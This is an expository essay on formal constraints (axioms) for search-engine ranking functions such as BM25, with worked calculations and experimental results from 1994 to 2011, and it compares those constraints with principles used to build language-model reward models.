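# Formal constraints on search ranking, and what they teach about reward models built from principles

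## How search engines score documents and reward models score answers

Information retrieval is the field of computer science that studies how to find documents that meet a person's need. Every search engine has a ranking function, which scores each document for a query so that the engine can sort the documents. Since 2004, researchers in the field have written constraints, which are formal statements of which document should score higher under given conditions, and have checked ranking functions against them.

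Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, now face a similar job. They train these systems with reward models, which score answers, and they increasingly build the reward models from principles in ordinary language, such as "support claims with evidence". Whether they can learn from the work on search depends first on how alike the two kinds of score are.

### From a query to a score

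A person with an information need types a query, usually a few words long, into a search engine. Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, treat the query as a representation of the need that is "not necessarily very good or very complete". For example, someone who types "python" may want to buy a snake or learn a programming language. Robertson and Zaragoza consider a document relevant if the user judges that it meets the need.

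Matching words can also mislead in smaller ways. *Explainable Information Retrieval* (Anand, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) includes a ranking for the query "can you do yoga from a chair" in which the top five documents score between 9.37 and 9.29. A buying guide to yoga ball chairs ranks fourth with 9.31, the same score as a page on seated yoga twists. The guide contains the right words but probably doesn't help the person asking.

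Classic ranking functions treat a document as a bag of words, which is a list of its words with a count for each and no record of their order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" are the same bag. The system usually drops prepositions and other very common words first, and trims the rest to their stems so that "chairs" matches "chair".

In *Simple, proven approaches to text retrieval*, Robertson and Spärck Jones (1994) advise giving each query word a weight rather than just counting how many of the words a document contains. They base the weight on three sources. Term frequency (TF) is the number of times the word occurs in the document. Inverse document frequency (IDF) is higher for words found in fewer documents. They define it as log(N/n), where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. With natural logarithms and a million documents,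 a word that occurs in 1,000 of them has an IDF of 6.9, and a word that occurs in half of them has an IDF of 0.7. The third source is the document's length. A long document has more chances to match a query because it contains more words, so ranking functions offset this advantage with length normalization.

BM25 is a standard formula that combines all three. Many people call it Okapi, after the system that first ran it, according to Stanford NLP's *Okapi BM25*. For each query word that occurs in the document, BM25 computes

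IDF × TF × (k1 + 1) / (k1 × (1 − b + b × L) + TF)

and the document's score is the sum of these weights. L is the document's length divided by the average length in the collection. The system's builder sets the constants k1 and b.

The constant k1 controls how quickly repeated occurrences of a query word stop adding to a document's score. With k1 = 2 and a document of average length, one occurrence adds the word's IDF once, two add 1.5 times the IDF, four add twice the IDF, and a hundred add 2.94 times. The total never exceeds three times the IDF. In the million-document collection, an average-length document that contains the rare word once will therefore always score higher than one that only repeats the common word, which can never contribute more than about 2.1. When k1 = 0, a word adds its IDF once, no matter how often it occurs.

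The constant b sets the strength of length normalization, from none at 0 to full at 1. With b = 0.75, two occurrences of a term in a document twice the average length earn 1.09 times the IDF, compared with 1.5 times in a document of average length. Builders usually choose a value between the extremes because collections contain documents that are long for different reasons. Robertson and Zaragoza distinguish verbosity, where an author uses more words to say the same thing, from scope, where the author covers more material. Only verbosity is a reason to divide the counts by the length.

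Theory determined only part of this formula. The underlying probabilistic model assumes that a document either is or is not about the concept a word denotes, and that the word's frequency depends on whether it is. According to Robertson and Zaragoza, this led to a messy expression with parameters that were hard to estimate. BM25's designers therefore identified the expression's main properties: it is zero when the word is absent, rises with each occurrence, and levels off towards a ceiling. They then chose a simple curve because it had the same properties. The model gives no guidance on k1 and b. In experiments, a k1 between 1.2 and 2 and a b between 0.5 and 0.8 work well.

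### How researchers test a ranking

Such experiments need a test collection. According to Stanford NLP's *Information retrieval system evaluation*, a page from an online textbook, it has three parts: documents, information needs expressible as queries, and human judgments of which documents are relevant to which need. Results vary widely between needs, so the rule of thumb is to use at least 50. Researchers should tune k1 and b on a separate collection, because fitting them to the test queries makes the system look better than it is. In a large collection, assessors can't judge every document for every need, so they usually judge a pool of the top results from several systems.

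The most common measure in this literature is mean average precision (MAP), which runs from 0 to 1. For each relevant document in a ranking, precision is the share of documents up to and including that one that are relevant. A relevant document that the system missed counts as zero. The average precision for one need is the mean of these values over all its relevant documents. If three documents are relevant and the system puts them at ranks 1, 3 and 6, the values are 1, 2/3 and 1/2, and the average precision is 0.72. If the system misses the last of them, the average precision drops to 0.56. MAP is the mean of the average precision over all the needs in the collection.

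Good search systems score lower than a newcomer might expect. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results* gives a MAP of 0.2553 for a representative good system at the eighth Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared tests for search systems. A single system's scores commonly range from 0.1 to 0.7 across information needs. Zhai and Fang's *Axiomatic Analysis and Optimization of Information Retrieval Models* reports scores between 0.24 and 0.26 on that year's collection for four leading formulas derived in very different ways. A gain of 0.01 or 0.02 can therefore be as large as the whole gap between leading formulas.

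The judgments behind these numbers are not very reliable. Researchers measure agreement between judges with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Judges of relevance normally reach 0.67 to 0.8, which by convention is only "fair". According to Stanford NLP's *Assessing relevance*, swapping one judge's opinions for another's can change a system's score considerably but has little effect on which system comes out ahead. Test collections are usable because of this stability. However, Stanford NLP also cites work by Kekäläinen, who used four grades of relevance and argued that the choice of measure substantially changes the order of systems.

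### Scores for answers

A language model can write many different answers to one question, and often no program can check which is best. In *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on training language models, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. He explains that developers use preferences when there is no right answer. They also rely on people finding it easier to choose between two answers than to write a good one. So they collect preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one question and a label marking the better one.

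From many such pairs they train a reward model. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of a question and an answer into a single number, r. To connect that number with the labels, developers borrow a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another as σ(difference in r), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then adjusts the reward model to make this loss as small as possible, on average, over the pairs:

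loss = −log σ( r(question, chosen answer) − r(question, rejected answer) )

If the two answers get equal scores, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. The formula depends only on the gap between the scores. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score would leave every prediction unchanged.

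The reward model then replaces the human judge. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the language model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that score highly. Developers can also use the scores to build new training data or to pick the best of several answers. Some use no numerical layer and instead prompt a language model with written instructions to choose the better of two answers.

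### The two scores compared

*LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) maps language model alignment onto search. Many search systems work in two stages: a fast retriever collects candidate documents, and a slower, more accurate reranker puts them in order. Developers can use the reranker's scores to train a better retriever. In the paper's analogy, the language model is the retriever, since it produces candidate answers, and the reward model is the reranker.

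| | Ranking function | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| What gets a score | A query and a document | A question and an answer |
| Source of the score | A formula with tuned constants, or a neural network trained on examples | Usually a neural network trained on preference pairs |
| Human judgment behind it | Does this document meet the user's need? | Which of these answers is better? |
| What matters in the numbers | The order | The differences |
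| Main use | Sorting documents that already exist | Training a model to write new answers |

A reward model learns directly from comparisons. Comparisons shape BM25 scores less directly, as the builder tries several values of k1 and b and keeps those that best rank relevant documents above irrelevant ones. Both scores stand in for a human judgment that nobody can write down in full. Robertson and Zaragoza assume that a search system may have any kind of evidence about a document except whether it is relevant, which is the one fact the system needs. In Lambert's account, a reward model's single number has to cover helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's culture and the interface the annotator used.

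The likeness is weaker in the judgments behind the scores. Retrieval researchers commonly treat relevance as a yes-or-no property of one document, independent of the others. Robertson and Zaragoza concede that both parts of this assumption are debatable, but it gives the score a fairly definite target. Preferences between answers shift with context and framing, and on complicated questions they can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Under a 1947 theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, a single number can represent a person's preferences if they obey certain axioms, one of which rules out such circles. Lambert thinks that essentially none of the axioms hold for the preferences that reward models learn from.

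Search engines and reward models are also tested differently. MAP measures the ranking that the user would see. The usual test of a reward model measures how often it agrees with labels on preference pairs, and a reward model that does well on this test may still train a poor language model. Lambert calls this accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". Training against a reward model also changes the answers at every step, always towards whatever scores well, whereas sorting a collection leaves the documents as they were (though publishers who want a higher rank may rewrite them).

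### Constraints and principles

A constraint, which retrieval researchers also call an axiom, is a formal statement that, under given conditions, one document must score at least as high as another. Fang, Tao and Zhai (2004) proposed six in *A Formal Study of Information Retrieval Heuristics*. Put informally, one of them is that if the query is a single word and two documents are equally long, the document that contains the word more often should score higher. It takes only a little algebra to check that BM25 satisfies this constraint when k1 is above zero and the word's IDF is positive, since each extra occurrence then raises the score. At k1 = 0, BM25 fails because the two documents tie.

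The conditions matter because "reward frequent words" and "penalize long documents" are both sensible rules, but they conflict when a long document uses the query word more often than a short one. The example above avoids this conflict by fixing the length. Fang and colleagues wrote constraints partly to regulate such conflicts, and they stress that their constraints are necessary but not sufficient. Violating one makes a function suspect, but satisfying all six doesn't guarantee that it ranks well.

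A principle states a desired property of answers in ordinary language, usually without conditions. "Support claims with evidence" does not settle which answer should win when one cites more sources and the other is clearer, and a person or model still has to decide what counts as evidence. Lambert reprints a prompt for language models that act as judges, which includes the line "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." BM25's designers addressed a similar concern about length with the constant b. One can calculate the effect of b on any pair of documents, but it takes experiments to learn how much the line in the prompt changes a model's verdicts.

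One could tighten the principle about evidence into a constraint that if two answers are identical except that one backs its main claim with a sound source, that answer should score at least as high as the other. Someone would still have to judge whether the source is sound, and real answers seldom differ in only one respect. It would also be impossible to confirm by algebra that a reward model obeys the constraint. Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022), in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, note that researchers generally count BM25 among the models whose workings a person can trace. A large neural network is not one of these models, so developers have to build test cases and check whether the scores obey the constraint.

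Retrieval researchers have had two decades to find out which of their constraints improved search when a ranking function obeyed them, which conflicted so that no function could satisfy them all, and which people gamed by raising a document's score without helping the reader. The same questions apply to principles in reward models. Whether the answers also carry over is harder to determine, because a reward model combines more into its score than BM25 does, and the text it scores is optimized much more heavily to raise that score.

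## The first formal constraints and their tests, 1994 to 2004

Bruza and Huibers (1994), in *Investigating Aboutness Axioms using Information Fields*, wanted to compare retrieval systems by logical reasoning instead of experiments. They mapped each system onto a common framework, called an information field, and identified the axioms that govern when the system treats a document as being about a query. To demonstrate the method, they showed that Boolean retrieval, where the user joins words with operators such as AND and OR, is more powerful than a strict form of coordinate retrieval, which goes by the query words that a document shares. They cared more about the method than about this result. Völske, Bondarenko and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Axiomatic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models*, credit them with the first real mention of axioms in retrieval, though a few researchers had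 already modelled search with formal logic.

Researchers in this tradition didn't agree on the axioms. Bruza, Song and Wong write in *Aboutness from a commonsense perspective* that the proposed properties depended largely on the framework people started from, and that some were sound within one retrieval model but not from the user's point of view. The axioms also addressed only whether a document is about a query, which is little help in ranking a thousand matching documents.

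In *Some Simple Effective Approximations to the 2–Poisson Model for Probabilistic Weighted Retrieval*, Robertson and Walker (1994) chose the curve that BM25 uses to rank documents to match an informal list of properties. They left out one awkward property of the underlying theory, in which the weight can rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

They tested the curve with 50 queries on about 743,000 documents. A forerunner of BM25 with full length normalization reached an average precision of 0.300 with k1 = 1 and 0.199 with k1 = 0, where repeated occurrences add nothing. With k1 = 1 but no length normalization, it scored 0.214. Counting repetitions helped far more when the formula also adjusted for document length, so a list of properties for word counts alone was not enough.

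### The six constraints

In 2004, Fang and colleagues set out to define how term frequency, term rarity and document length should interact. Each of their constraints compares documents for a single query. In the table below, c(w, d) is the number of times word w occurs in document d, len(d) is the document's length in words, and f(d) is its score.

| Constraint | Conditions | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
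| TFC1 | The query is one word, w. len(d1) = len(d2) and c(w, d1) > c(w, d2). | f(d1) > f(d2) |
| TFC2 | The query is one word, w. d1, d2 and d3 are equally long. d1 contains w at least once, d2 contains it one more time than d1, and d3 one more time than d2. | f(d2) − f(d1) > f(d3) − f(d2) |
| TDC | The query contains w1 and w2. len(d1) = len(d2) and c(w1, d1) + c(w2, d1) = c(w1, d2) + c(w2, d2). IDF(w1) ≥ IDF(w2) and c(w1, d1) ≥ c(w1, d2). | f(d1) ≥ f(d2) |
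| LNC1 | d2 has one more occurrence than d1 of some word outside the query. Both have the same count of every query word. | f(d1) ≥ f(d2) |
| LNC2 | For some k > 1, len(d1) = k × len(d2), and c(w, d1) = k × c(w, d2) for every word w. | f(d1) ≥ f(d2) |
| TF-LNC | The query is one word, w. c(w, d1) > c(w, d2) and len(d1) = len(d2) + c(w, d1) − c(w, d2). | f(d1) > f(d2) |

TFC1 and TFC2 are the term frequency constraints. TFC1 requires that if two documents are equally long, the one with more occurrences of the query word scores higher. TFC2 requires each further occurrence to add less to the score than the one before, so going from one occurrence to two must add more than going from 100 to 101.

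Fang and colleagues infer from TFC2 that a document containing two query words should rank above an equally long one that only repeats one of them, if the words are equally rare and both documents contain the same total number of query word occurrences. BM25 ranks them this way. With k1 = 2 and documents of average length, a document scores twice the IDF for one occurrence of each word, and 1.5 times the IDF for two occurrences of the same word.

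TDC, the term discrimination constraint, concerns the trade-off between frequency and rarity. If two equally long documents contain the same total number of occurrences of two query words, the one with more of the rarer word should score at least as high. This contradicts the rule about covering both words, which follows from TFC2. Suppose "cobra" and "venom" are equally rare, and of two equally long documents, the first contains "cobra" ten times and never mentions "venom", while the second contains each word five times. Since "cobra" is at least as rare as "venom", the first document must score at least as high as the second under TDC, but lower under the rule that follows from TFC2.

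Fang and colleagues were surprised that none of the formulas they checked satisfied TDC in every case, but under their own definitions, no formula that rewards covering both query words can. For two words of nearly equal rarity, BM25 satisfies TDC only when the document with more of the rarer word also divides its occurrences more evenly between the two. Fang and colleagues later replaced TDC with a weaker constraint.

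The length normalization constraints, LNC1 and LNC2, set lower and upper limits on the penalty for document length. Under LNC1, adding a word that is not in the query must not raise a document's score, so padding cannot help. Under LNC2, appending copies of a document's text to itself any number of times must not lower its score, which keeps a formula from penalizing length too heavily. LNC2's inventors set aside the fact that readers don't want to read the same text twice.

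TF-LNC, which covers term frequency and length together, requires that adding occurrences of the query word raise a document's score even though the document gets longer. This rule also rewards publishers who stuff their pages with keywords. Combined with LNC1, it settles part of the conflict between rewarding frequent words and penalizing long documents. A document with more occurrences of the query word should score higher as long as its extra length does not exceed its extra occurrences.

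The constraints leave many ordinary cases for the designer to decide. If a 1,000-word document contains the query word five times and a 500-word document contains it three times, no combination of the constraints determines which should rank higher.

Fang and colleagues stated in 2004 that none of the six constraints follows from the others. Fang, Tao and Zhai corrected this in a later article, *Diagnostic Evaluation of Information Retrieval Models*, noting that TFC1 follows from LNC1 and TF-LNC. To see why, take two equally long documents and add the query word to the one with fewer occurrences until the counts match. By TF-LNC, its score rises. It now differs from the other document only in having more words from outside the query, so by LNC1 the other document scores at least as high. The other document must therefore have scored higher from the start, as TFC1 requires. No one could have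 found this redundancy in informal advice to reward frequent words and penalize long documents.

The constraints are necessary but not sufficient for a reasonable ranking function, as Robertson and Walker's 1994 experiments with the forerunner of BM25 show. With k1 = 50, the function satisfies every constraint except TDC in practically all cases, but its average precision was 0.179. With k1 = 0, it violates TFC1 but scored 0.199. With k1 = 2, it scored 0.303. All the settings above zero satisfy the same constraints, so only an experiment could show that 2 works better than 50.

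### Bounds on the constants

Fang and colleagues tested BM25 and two formulas from other traditions, pivoted normalization and the Dirichlet prior method, against such constraints. For each test, they substituted the constraint's conditions into the formula and worked out when the required inequality held. It could hold for all documents, only for some, or only for some values of the formula's constants.

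Pivoted normalization comes from the vector space model, which represents queries and documents as lists of numbers and ranks documents by their similarity to the query. For a word that occurs once in the query, the formula gives the weight

IDF × (1 + ln(1 + ln TF)) / (1 − s + s × L)

where L is again the document's length divided by the average length. The constant s, called the slope, plays the part that b plays in BM25. At s = 0 the formula ignores length, and larger values penalize long documents more.

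LNC2 limits how large s can be. Take a document of average length that contains the query word c times, so that L = 1 and the bottom of the fraction is 1. Now paste the text together k times. The new document contains the word k × c times and has L = k. Write B for the top of the fraction before copying and A for the top afterwards:

B = 1 + ln(1 + ln c)

A = 1 + ln(1 + ln(k × c))

The IDF is the same on both sides and cancels if it is positive. LNC2 then requires

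A / (1 − s + s × k) ≥ B

and solving for s gives

s ≤ (A/B − 1) / (k − 1)

For a document that contains the word once, doubling the text (k = 2) gives A = 1.53 and B = 1, so s can be at most 0.53. The limit falls to 0.22 for two occurrences, 0.12 for five, and 0.09 for ten. It also falls as k rises, so a document with one occurrence has a limit of 0.29 at k = 4. Fang and colleagues concluded that s should generally be below 0.4, which is only a rule of thumb.

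If the slope s is too large, doubling a document's text can lower its score. With s = 0.5, a query term that occurs twice in a document of average length has a weight of 1.53 times its IDF. Doubling the text produces four occurrences at twice the average length, and the weight drops by almost a fifth, to 1.25 times the IDF, even though the relative word frequencies are unchanged.

The experimental results matched the analysis. Fang and colleagues tried a range of slopes on 25 combinations of document collection and query type, and the best slope was always between 0.01 and 0.3. Average precision was much worse at large values, so there is little reason to try them when tuning the formula.

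A formula should not necessarily satisfy LNC2 for every document. The largest slope s that satisfies it approaches zero as a query term occurs more often, so only s = 0 works for all documents, and that removes length normalization. For queries written as sentences, the best s was never below 0.1. At s = 0.2, a common best value, doubling an average-length document that contains a query term five times lowers its score. The best settings therefore violated LNC2 for some documents, presumably because penalizing length helped more on others.

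BM25 has no such limit on b. Copying a document k times multiplies both TF and L by k. Dividing the numerator and denominator of BM25's weight by k then gives back the original weight, except that 1 − b in the denominator becomes (1 − b)/k. The weight thus rises if b is below 1 and stays the same if b = 1. Fang and colleagues therefore expected BM25 to be less sensitive to b than pivoted normalization is to s, and they found that it was when they varied b from 0.1 to 1.

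The Dirichlet prior method comes from the language modelling approach, which ranks a document by how probable the query would be if someone drew words at random from a distribution based on that document. Since one document is a small sample of text, the method mixes in word frequencies from the whole collection. A constant, μ, sets how much weight the collection gets. For a query of one word, the score is

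ln(1 + TF / (μ × p)) + ln(μ / (len(d) + μ))

where p is the word's share of all the words in the collection. LNC2 holds here whenever the word is at least as frequent in the document as in the collection. If a word makes up one in every thousand words of the collection, a 500-word document needs to contain it only once. Content words normally pass this test, so the method rarely penalizes long documents too much.

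Fang and colleagues also used TDC to derive a lower limit on μ. If the more common of two query words occurs about once per average-length document and the other is much rarer, μ must exceed the average document length multiplied by c(w1, d1) − c(w2, d2). They predicted that a very small μ would perform badly, and the experiments again supported the prediction. The best μ exceeded the average document length in every combination. On the news collection, for instance, the best μ was between 2,000 and 8,000, while the average article had 454 words.

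This success is weaker evidence for the constraints than it looks. The limit on μ came from TDC, which Fang and colleagues later judged possibly too strong. After they weakened it, their analysis no longer gave any limit on μ. A small μ did perform badly, but they did not keep the version of TDC that predicted this.

### Why BM25 penalized common words

BM25's main problem was its IDF. The simple version, log(N/n), is never negative. The original BM25 uses

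IDF = ln( (N − df + 0.5) / (df + 0.5) )

where df, the document frequency, is the number of documents that contain the word. For rare words the two versions are almost equal. When a word occurs in more than half of the documents, however, the fraction is below 1 and its logarithm is negative.

In a collection of 1,000 documents, a word that appears in 600 of them has an IDF of ln(400.5/600.5), or about −0.41. With k1 = 1.2 and b = 0.75, an average-length document gets −0.41 for the word if it contains it once, −0.56 if twice, and −0.72 if five times. A document without the word gets 0 and ranks above all of them.

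Nearly every constraint then fails. TFC1 fails because more occurrences lower the score. TFC2 fails because the second occurrence changes the score by −0.15 and the third by −0.08, so successive changes increase when they should decrease. When padding doubles the length of the document that contains the word once, its score rises from −0.41 to −0.29, which violates LNC1. Joining the same document to a copy of itself lowers its score to −0.43, which violates LNC2. TF-LNC fails because adding the query word lowers the score. TDC, which BM25 already satisfied only in some cases, still holds in some.

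Robertson's *Understanding Inverse Document Frequency* explains where the negative weight comes from. The underlying theory compares how often a word appears in relevant and irrelevant documents. Without relevance judgments, a search engine has to estimate both. The original formula in effect assumes that half of the relevant documents contain any given query word, and that the collection as a whole represents the irrelevant documents. A word that occurs in 60% of the collection then looks more typical of irrelevant documents than of relevant ones, so the theory gives it a weight of ln(0.4/0.6), the same −0.41.

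Robertson calls this "a somewhat odd prediction for a query term", since a user presumably typed the word in order to find it. He and Walker had already blamed the problem in 1997 on the assumption that a relevant document has a fixed one-half chance of containing the word. If that chance is instead assumed to be higher for words that are common in the collection, the weight becomes ln((N + 0.5)/(df + 0.5)), which is 0.51 in the example.

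The negative IDF was already known, and Fang and colleagues cite the 1997 work, but they predicted which searches it would damage. Keyword queries seldom contain words that occur in most documents, while queries written as sentences often include words like "the" and "of". They expected the original BM25 to do worse on these verbose queries, and to recover if they replaced its IDF with the one from pivoted normalization, ln((N + 1)/df), which is always positive. With that change, BM25 satisfies every constraint except TDC.

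### The test on seven collections

Fang and colleagues tested the prediction on news articles, technical reports, government documents, a mixture of these three, a set of web pages, and the collections from the seventh and eighth TREC conferences. Each collection held between 165,000 and 528,000 documents. The average document length ranged from 117 words for the technical reports to 1,338 for the government documents.

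They used four types of query: a short title, a longer list of keywords, a one-sentence description, and a description of several sentences. They used the keyword lists on only four of the collections. They reduced words to their stems but did not remove common words. For each formula, they tried a range of constants and reported the best result. Because they chose the constants using the test queries, the scores are somewhat inflated, but this applies to every formula.

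The table shows the average precision on the longest verbose queries.

| Collection | Pivoted normalization | Dirichlet prior | Original BM25 | BM25 with new IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Technical reports | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Government documents | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Mixture of the three | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| Web pages | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
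| TREC-7 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| TREC-8 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Changing BM25's IDF raised its score on the news articles from 0.03 to 0.30, and from 0.08 to 0.19 on one-sentence queries over the same articles. The change improved BM25 on every collection for both types of verbose query, and the gains were statistically significant. On short keyword queries, the two versions had identical scores to two decimal places on all seven collections, and on long keyword queries their scores never differed by more than 0.01.

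This is good evidence about the cause of the failure, because only one component of the formula changed. Scores recovered on the queries where the analysis had located the problem, and stayed the same on queries that seldom contain very common words. The web pages are a partial exception. The original BM25 did fairly well on them even with verbose queries, and Fang and colleagues don't explain why.

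In every collection, the new IDF helped more on the long descriptions than on single sentences. A likely reason is that the descriptions repeat words. The version of BM25 in these tests multiplies each word's weight by a factor almost equal to the number of times the word occurs in the query. If a description uses "the" ten times, BM25 therefore counts the word almost ten times against every document that contains it.

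The size of the collapse also depended on keeping common words in the queries. Robertson and Walker had removed about 250 of these words in their 1994 tests. Their forerunner of BM25 used the same IDF that later failed, yet it reached an average precision of 0.360 on queries that still averaged 81 words. The documents and queries were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but long queries clearly didn't make the formula fail by themselves.

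Fang and colleagues later defended their decision to keep common words, arguing that a robust formula should discount them without help and that removing them would have added another setting to tune. That is reasonable as a test of the formula. However, the score of 0.03 is for BM25 without a safeguard that its designers used, so it exaggerates how poorly a working system would have served its users.

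### Differences the constraints did not predict

Fang and colleagues concluded that formulas that satisfy more constraints appear to perform better. Most of the evidence for this is the collapse in the original BM25's performance. The pattern is hard to find among the formulas that worked. BM25 with the new IDF satisfies more of the constraints than the Dirichlet prior method does, but on one-sentence queries the Dirichlet method led by at most 0.02 on six collections and tied on the seventh.

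Some differences were larger. On long keyword queries, pivoted normalization beat the repaired BM25 by 0.33 to 0.28 on the government documents but lost by 0.27 to 0.33 on the mixed collection. Both gaps are large by the standards of the field, and the constraints gave no reason to expect either gap or the reversal.

A related paper, *An Exploration of Formalized Information Retrieval Heuristics* by Fang, Tao and Zhai, appears to offer a second successful prediction. They used four constraints to examine four measures of how much the distribution of words in a document differs from that in the query. Three measures had nearly the same constraint results, and their scores were within 0.001 of one another on every type of query. The fourth, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, scored 0.03 on short keyword queries, where the others scored 0.19. Fang, Tao and Zhai had predicted a poor result because,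 by their algebra, more occurrences of the query word lower a document's score.

The paper's algebra contains a sign error. A smaller divergence means a better match, so the paper scores each document by the negative of its divergence, but it then analyses the divergence itself as the score. With the sign corrected, the score for a one-word query rises with each occurrence of the word, as it should. The measure did perform terribly, but the violation the paper describes cannot be the reason, so the case should not count as a success for the constraints.

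The six constraints also leave out important parts of a ranking function, such as how often a word occurs in the query. When Robertson and Walker counted every repetition of a query word in full, instead of counting each word once, average precision on their long queries rose from 0.263 to 0.360. As recently as 2025, Sharifymoghaddam, Ge and colleagues found in *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT* that a variant of BM25 with a different treatment of the query consistently beat the standard version on long, multi-sentence queries. The gains were largely specific to BRIGHT, a benchmark for searches that require reasoning, and did not carry over well to five others.

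Fang and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis could not show which of two functions was better if both satisfied the same constraints. They attributed this to accepting only constraints that every reasonable ranking function must satisfy, which inevitably kept the list short.

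## Constraints revised, extended and retested, 2005 to 2020

The first constraints helped researchers reject a formula but gave them little help in finding a better one. In 2005, Fang and Zhai tried to use the constraints to find better formulas by searching for new ones that were similar to existing formulas and satisfied the constraints. Fang and colleagues later described the results as robust and effective.

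*An axiomatic comparison of learned term-weighting schemes in information retrieval* (Cummins and O'Riordan, 2008) summarizes how the search builds a formula from three smaller functions. The first scores a one-word document for a one-word query. The second gives the change in score from adding a word to the document, and the third gives the change from adding a word to the query. Applying the last two repeatedly extends the score to any document and any query.

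Building scores this way made one constraint stricter. For one-word queries, TF-LNC requires extra occurrences of the query word to raise a document's score. In the 2005 version, adding any query word to any document must raise its score, however long the query is. Cummins and O'Riordan found that no efficient formula of the time always met this requirement. In their example, a formula adds up the weights of the query words in a document and divides by the document's length. Five words with weights 10, 2, 50, 100 and 20 give 182/5, or 36.4. Adding a sixth query word with a weight of 1 lowers the score to 183/6, or 30.5, because the extra length reduces what the other five words contribute. A BM25 score can also fall when the added word has a very low IDF.

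A formula could obey the stricter rule by subtracting an amount for each word outside the query instead of dividing by length. However, scoring a document would then require examining every word in it, about 150 on average in Cummins and O'Riordan's collections, rather than only the few in the query. They kept the fast formulas and weakened the constraint, so that only the part of the score from the added word has to rise.

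Other new constraints covered evidence that the first six left out. In 2006, Fang and Zhai proposed constraints on related words, which let a page about cars get credit for the query "automobile". In 2007, Tao and Zhai proposed that a document should score higher if the query words are close together, a proximity constraint that bag-of-words formulas can't satisfy.

*Two-Stage Document Length Normalization for Information Retrieval* (Na, 2014) provides some evidence that rewarding proximity between query words helps. Na compared the Dirichlet prior method with an extension that also counts neighbouring query words when they form an exact phrase or fall within a window of eight words. The extension significantly raised MAP in all nine combinations of three collections and three query types, by 0.01 to 0.03.

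### The rewritten TDC

In their 2011 article, Fang and colleagues gave the query "SVM tutorial" as a counterexample to the original TDC, which favours the document with more of the rarer query word. "SVM" (support vector machine, a machine learning method) is the rarer word, so TDC requires a document that contains it 99 times and "tutorial" once to score at least as high as an equally long document that contains each word 50 times. The second document is much more likely to be a tutorial.

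BM25 violates the old TDC here. With k1 = 1.2 and documents of average length, 99 occurrences of "SVM" contribute 2.17 times the term's IDF to the score, and 50 occurrences contribute 2.15 times. BM25 therefore ranks the balanced document higher unless the IDF of "SVM" is more than 45 times that of "tutorial".

Under the new TDC, if one copy of a document gains some occurrences of the rarer query word and another copy gains equally many of the more common one, the first must score higher. Fang and colleagues also made the rule about covering both query words, which they had previously inferred from TFC2, a separate constraint, TFC3. That made seven constraints, and by their analysis BM25 with the repaired IDF satisfies all of them.

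The revision may have corrected the constraint or only fitted it to the best formula. The "SVM tutorial" example is a good reason to change it, because it depends on what a searcher would want and not on how BM25 behaves. The old TDC also contradicted the rule about covering both words, so they could not both be kept. Fang and colleagues note that Shi and colleagues had proposed essentially the same weaker constraint in 2005.

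However, researchers learn little from the new TDC. BM25, pivoted normalization and the Dirichlet prior method all satisfy it unconditionally. Fang and colleagues did not test whether formulas that satisfy it rank documents better than formulas that satisfy the old one.

Read literally, the new wording of TDC still fails to exclude the case that prompted it. Suppose a document contains "SVM" 50 times and "tutorial" once. Adding "SVM" 49 times gives the lopsided document, and adding "tutorial" 49 times gives the balanced one, yet TDC requires the lopsided document to score higher. To avoid this result, the constraint must apply only when the starting document contains the rarer word, here "SVM", no more often than the more common one. Fang and colleagues attach that condition to a consequence of TDC but not to TDC itself. With the condition, BM25 satisfies the constraint. The revision was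 therefore a reasonable correction, though imperfectly worded, and BM25's record of satisfying the constraints is not evidence for it.

Fang and colleagues had better evidence for the term frequency constraints from a fourth formula, PL2, which scores a word by how far its frequency in a document departs from what chance would produce. They showed algebraically that PL2 can lower a document's score for extra occurrences of a query word if the word averages about one or more occurrences per document. They predicted that PL2 would do badly on verbose queries, as the original BM25 had, and repaired it by making it ignore words that common.

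On the longest verbose queries, the repair raised average precision from 0.09 to 0.27 on web pages, from 0.09 to 0.25 on government documents, and from 0.24 to 0.29 on news. Scores on keyword queries did not change. Fang and colleagues concede that removing very common words beforehand might have had a similar effect. Still, the same violation caused the same kind of failure in two formulas derived in unrelated ways, and this is stronger support than the BM25 result alone.

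### Altering the documents

Good formulas often satisfy the same constraints, so Fang and colleagues also compared the formulas by experiment. They altered the documents in a test collection in ways that should not change which ones are relevant, such as repeating a document's text or adding meaningless words. They relied on the TREC convention that a document is relevant if any part of it is, though a reader might disagree when a page is mostly meaningless words.

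For each formula, they recorded MAP as the alteration grew and divided the area under the resulting curve by the area under a flat line at the starting value. A ratio of 1 means the alteration had no effect on average. The table shows averages over six collections with short keyword queries.

| Alteration | Pivoted normalization | BM25 | Dirichlet prior | PL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy every document's text the same number of times | 0.850 | 0.927 | 0.826 | 0.928 |
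| Add the same number of meaningless words to every document | 0.940 | 0.932 | 0.896 | 0.882 |
| Add meaningless words in proportion to length | 1 | 1 | 0.826 | 1 |
| Bring all documents to the same length | 0.914 | 0.845 | 0.883 | 0.864 |
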